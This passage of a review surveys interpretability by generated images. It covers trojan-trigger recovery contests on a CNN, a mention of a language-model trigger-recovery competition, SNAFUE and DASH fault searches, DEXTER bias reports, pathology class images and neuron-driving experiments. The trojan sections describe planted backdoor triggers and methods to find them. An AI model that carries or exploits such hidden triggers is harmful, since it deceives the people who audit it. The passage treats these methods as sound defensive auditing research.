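*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition on the same network. Its first challenge was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known triggers. Yun's team did so with a refined version of the retrained generator, which penalizes patches that resemble the target class. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks three other entries below the team's entry.

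The second challenge was to use any method to name four triggers that the organizers had kept secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and teammates | Generated patches | 4 |
| Nicolson | A list of words | 4 |
| Moore and teammates | A generated trigger, redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Class images | 3 |
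| Nguyen | Patches cut from real images (SNAFUE) | 1 |

This is the better of the two tests, because entrants couldn't tune their methods to triggers they already knew. Its results are also less favourable to generated images, since one of the two perfect scores came from a method that doesn't generate any. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, converts a word into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how much moving in that direction would raise the class score. It then lists the words that matter more to the suspect classifier than to an ordinary one. Yun's team also compared the suspect classifier with a clean one, which an auditor who has only the suspect model couldn't do.

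Tagade and Rumbelow found that with plain logit maximization, the class's ordinary features tended to obscure the triggers, so they had to change the objective to make the triggers visible. Nobody in the competition solved the style triggers.

Similar contests now exist for language models. VIPL (2025), a Chinese research group, won a track of a NeurIPS 2024 competition in which teams recovered planted triggers from models. This task differs slightly from the one in Casper's surveys, which measured how well generated examples helped people recognize a trigger.

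### Faults that nobody planted

Trojans are usually very strong associations, so they may be easier to find than accidental faults, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They also looked for accidental ones, in a ResNet-18, using SNAFUE. For a pair of classes such as "envelope" and "carton", it works as follows:

1. Generate ten patches that make the classifier label photographs of envelopes "carton".
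2. Compare the activations that these patches produce in a late layer with those of 265,457 patches from real images.
3. Take the 300 most similar real patches, leaving out any that the classifier itself considers likely to be a carton.
4. Paste each one into 50 photographs of envelopes, and keep the ten that raise the carton score most.

For this pair, the patches that worked were cats. Presumably the training photographs of cartons include many with a cat inside, which would make this the same kind of fault as the arm in the dumbbell images. Patches of young children made the model label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Other results are harder to attribute to the training data. For example, patches of black and white birds made the model label photographs as killer whales, and patches of red or orange cars made it label them as fiddler crabs.

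The generated patches narrowed the search. Pasting all 265,457 real patches into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the classifier for each pair of classes. Testing 300 takes 15,000 runs, and generating the ten patches takes about 20,000 more.

Casper and colleagues repeated this for 5,000 pairs, matching each class with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. Of the resulting 50,000 real patches, 6.9% changed the label to the target class on at least half of the photographs, even though the classifier didn't recognize the patches themselves as that class. When they ran the same test with patches cut from the middle of photographs of the target class, 10.4% succeeded, which is only about one and a half times the rate.

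The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make clothing look like traffic objects, only one real patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs. The combined pictures, such as a cat pasted over an envelope, are also artificial, even though both parts are real.

*DASH* (2025) finds complete real images in which a vision-language model reports objects that aren't there. One version generates an image for which the model answers "yes" to "Can you see a dining table in this image?" while a separate object detector finds no table. It then searches ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for similar pictures and keeps those that also get a false "yes". The generated image is only a search query, so it doesn't matter much if it looks odd or if the diffusion model added something to it. Generated images aren't essential to the search, since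 another version of *DASH* uses text queries written by a language model instead.

### DEXTER's words and DEXTER's reports

DEXTER searches for prompts that lead a diffusion model to produce pictures of a class. Carnemolla and colleagues tested it on two image collections with known shortcuts. The people who built Waterbirds arranged it so that most photographs of water birds show water and most photographs of land birds show land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few of the people labelled "blonde" are men.

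DEXTER's search used only the classifier, without any of these photographs. It found no bird names for the two bird classes, only "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. For "blonde", it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

Carnemolla and colleagues then used these words on the real photographs. They had CLIP judge which class's words each photograph matched best, which separated, for example, land birds on land from land birds on water. They retrained the classifier to do well on every group and measured its accuracy on the group where it did worst:

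| How the groups were found | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| Captions of misclassified photographs | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The words led to about as much improvement as the correct labels did, which is good evidence that the words were right. But captioning the photographs that the classifier gets wrong worked equally well. Retraining requires photographs anyway, so generation saves little here. It mainly helps somebody who has a model but not the data.

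The evidence for DEXTER's written bias reports is weaker. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced photographs and one on photographs with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The reports on the biased classifier did mention gender, but the report on the younger group noted only a "slight focus" on men, after listing possible biases in skin tone and facial features that the researchers had not introduced. This is weak evidence because a report that lists several possible biases will often include the real one.

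People gave these reports an average of about 4 out of 5, but they already knew whether the classifier had a gender bias. In a fairer test, they would not know this and would try to identify which classifier each report describes.

Carnemolla and colleagues also produced reports on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The reports list "jeep" as biased in a standard ResNet50 but not in a robust one, and "baseball player" as biased in all four classifiers examined. The team checked the reports' cues only on newly generated pictures, so the faults remain plausible guesses until somebody tests them on real photographs, for instance by comparing baseball players on a field with players elsewhere.

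### Class images and atlases for cancer tissue

In medicine, inversion could let an expert recognize what a model has learned, or notice that it has learned something strange. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could recognize what classifiers of stained tissue had learned. They built the classifiers by training a new final layer on top of UNI, a vision transformer trained on pathology images, and left UNI's own weights unchanged.

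One classifier sorted images from colorectal cancer slides into nine classes: fat, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, tumour, the connective tissue around a tumour, and empty background. It was right 92% of the time. Three others distinguished between up to 11 types of cancer, including cancers of the breast, lung, prostate, kidney, colon and skin. They were right 82% to 86% of the time.

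The researchers made class images with the Fourier method, and activation atlases (maps of images generated from averaged activations) from a middle layer. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then labelled real and generated images independently. The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often pairs of pathologists agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

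If the pathologists used nine labels equally often, two of them would agree by chance on 11% of images. A κ of 0.75 would then mean that two pathologists agreed on 78% of images, and a κ of 0.31 would mean they agreed on 39%.

| What the pathologists labelled | κ |
|---|---|
| Nine tissue classes, real images | 0.75 |
| Nine tissue classes, atlas images | 0.58 |
| Nine tissue classes, class images | 0.31 |
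| Five cancers, atlas images, related types merged | 0.82 |
| Five cancers, atlas images, all types separate | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers, atlas images, related types merged | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, atlas images, all types separate | 0.11 |

The class images worked for tissue with a distinctive appearance. Fat showed up as large empty bubbles with thin walls, and lymphocytes as dense crowds of small dark nuclei. The pathologists had trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around tumours, both of which contain long thin cells and stain pink. Class images of cancers were much worse. The pathologists repeatedly labelled breast cancer as kidney cancer, and both kidney cancer and melanoma as lymphoma. The images of gland-forming cancers all showed similar gland-like patterns, whichever organ the cancer came from.

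Gustav and colleagues argue that this ambiguity comes from the tissue itself, since the pathologists also agreed less on real images of the harder classes. The tissue is probably part of the explanation, but it can't account for the drop from 0.75 to 0.31, because the classes were the same and only the images differed. The classifier also separates the 11 cancers with 86% accuracy, so it must be using differences that the generated images did not convey.

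Kappa measures agreement, so four pathologists who all made the same mistakes would get a perfect score. Asking them to name the tissue also can't reveal whether the classifier uses a shortcut. The cancer images had no correction for differences in staining, so a classifier could in principle learn that one cancer's slides tend to be pinker. A pathologist might correctly label a pink image "melanoma" without anyone learning that the classifier had relied on the colour.

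So far, experts have recognized some of the model's classes in the generated images, but the images haven't exposed a fault or revealed anything new about cancer. Two other biomedical studies have had similar results. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* inverted features of a network trained on more than 100,000 images of neurons, some of them grown from the cells of people with Parkinson's disease. The generated images matched known structures, such as mitochondria clustered around the nucleus. This is reassuring, but researchers who know what a cell contains may be quick to see those structures in an ambiguous image.

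*Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, 2026) examines why a network that counts bacterial colonies performs poorly when there are three or more. It concludes that the similar appearance of clusters of different sizes matters more than the shortage of training examples for large clusters. The paper uses generated images alongside activation and attribution maps, but the generated images cover only the first two filters in each layer, so they can't show much about how the network distinguishes three colonies from four.

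### Showing the images to real neurons

Neuroscientists also build network models of the brain's visual areas. They record how neurons respond to photographs, train a network to predict the responses, and test it on photographs it hasn't seen. A model can pass this test for the wrong reasons. Suppose a neuron responds to curved outlines, but the model predicts its response from the amount of green. If most of the curved things in the photographs are leaves, the predictions will be good. But an image generated to maximize the model's predicted response will be plain green, and the real neuron will barely respond to it.

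Generating an image therefore tests the model more severely than fitting recorded data does. The image is usually unlike anything in the recordings, and the search selects for a high score from the model, even if that score is wrong. Adversarial examples show how easily this produces an input that only the model responds to. Three groups published experiments of this general kind in 2019.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. They fitted a model that predicted firing rates from the activations of a network trained to recognize objects. They then generated images to maximize firing at chosen recording sites and showed them to the monkeys. The images drove 68% of the sites above the highest firing rate that natural images had produced, compared with 1% expected by chance.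 In a harder test, images meant to activate one site while keeping the others quiet succeeded 76% of the time.

In the same study, the model explained 89% of the variation in the neurons' responses to natural images, which are the usual test, but 54% for the generated images. Both figures exclude noise, the variation that occurs even when the monkey sees the same picture again. The model had clearly learned something real about these neurons, but the usual test made it look considerably better than it was.

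In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They trained a network to predict the neurons' responses and used it to generate the images predicted to excite individual neurons most. The same neurons responded significantly more strongly to these images than to control images.

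Many of the generated images contained complex shapes, of kinds common in natural scenes, instead of simple stripes. This was a discovery, because the textbook view is that neurons in this area respond best to small patches of parallel stripes. An experimenter who showed only stripes would never have found this, because the recordings could reveal only which stripes a neuron prefers.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used no model of the neuron. They showed a monkey images from a generator, recorded how strongly a neuron in the inferotemporal cortex (a late visual area) responded to each, and created new images from those that drew the strongest responses. This is evolutionary search using a neuron's responses in place of a classifier's outputs. Some of the final images resembled animals or people the monkey knew, while others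 fitted no obvious category.

Every score came from the real neuron, so the search couldn't exploit a model's mistakes. But it didn't test any predictions about the neuron, and it could only find images that the generator, one of Dosovitskiy and Brox's, could make.

Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022) later used such models in *State-Dependent Pupil Dilation Rapidly Shifts Visual Feature Selectivity*, and found that neurons in the mouse visual cortex shift their preference toward ultraviolet light when the animal becomes active. Further experiments traced this shift to the pupil, which widens and lets in more light, changing which receptors in the eye contribute most to vision.

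This kind of test doesn't require generated inputs. *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used a model to pick existing sentences that were predicted to strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in new volunteers. The test is severe because the model makes extreme predictions before anybody records the responses. The face-like images generated from the brain model TRIBE v2 haven't been tested this way. They agree with what neuroscientists already knew about the target area, but nobody measured a brain's response to them.

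### What made success possible

Nobody had to understand the images for the neuroscience experiments to succeed. An electrode measured the response to each one, so a strange texture was as useful as a clear picture of a face. *DASH* and SNAFUE don't need a person to interpret images until their final step, and by then a program has replaced the generated image with real ones. The pathology study depended on an expert recognizing the generated image, and such images have repeatedly proved hard to recognize.

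Choosing a suitable search objective also helped. The patch methods in the trojan study searched for anything else that would produce the label, and the monkey experiments searched for inputs that would activate one site while the others stayed quiet. The pathology study only maximized the class score, which mostly produces the typical appearance of a class and is unlikely to show an unexpected cue.

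Generated examples helped most when the available data lacked the relevant inputs, as with planted patches, or when researchers had been choosing test images by habit, as with stripes. When suitable photographs were available, as in Waterbirds, examining the model's mistakes worked just as well.

The pathology study could use similar designs. A researcher who suspects from a class image that the classifier relies on pink staining could recolour real melanoma slides, predict how far the melanoma score should fall, and then run the classifier. This test would not require pathologists to agree on what the generated image shows.
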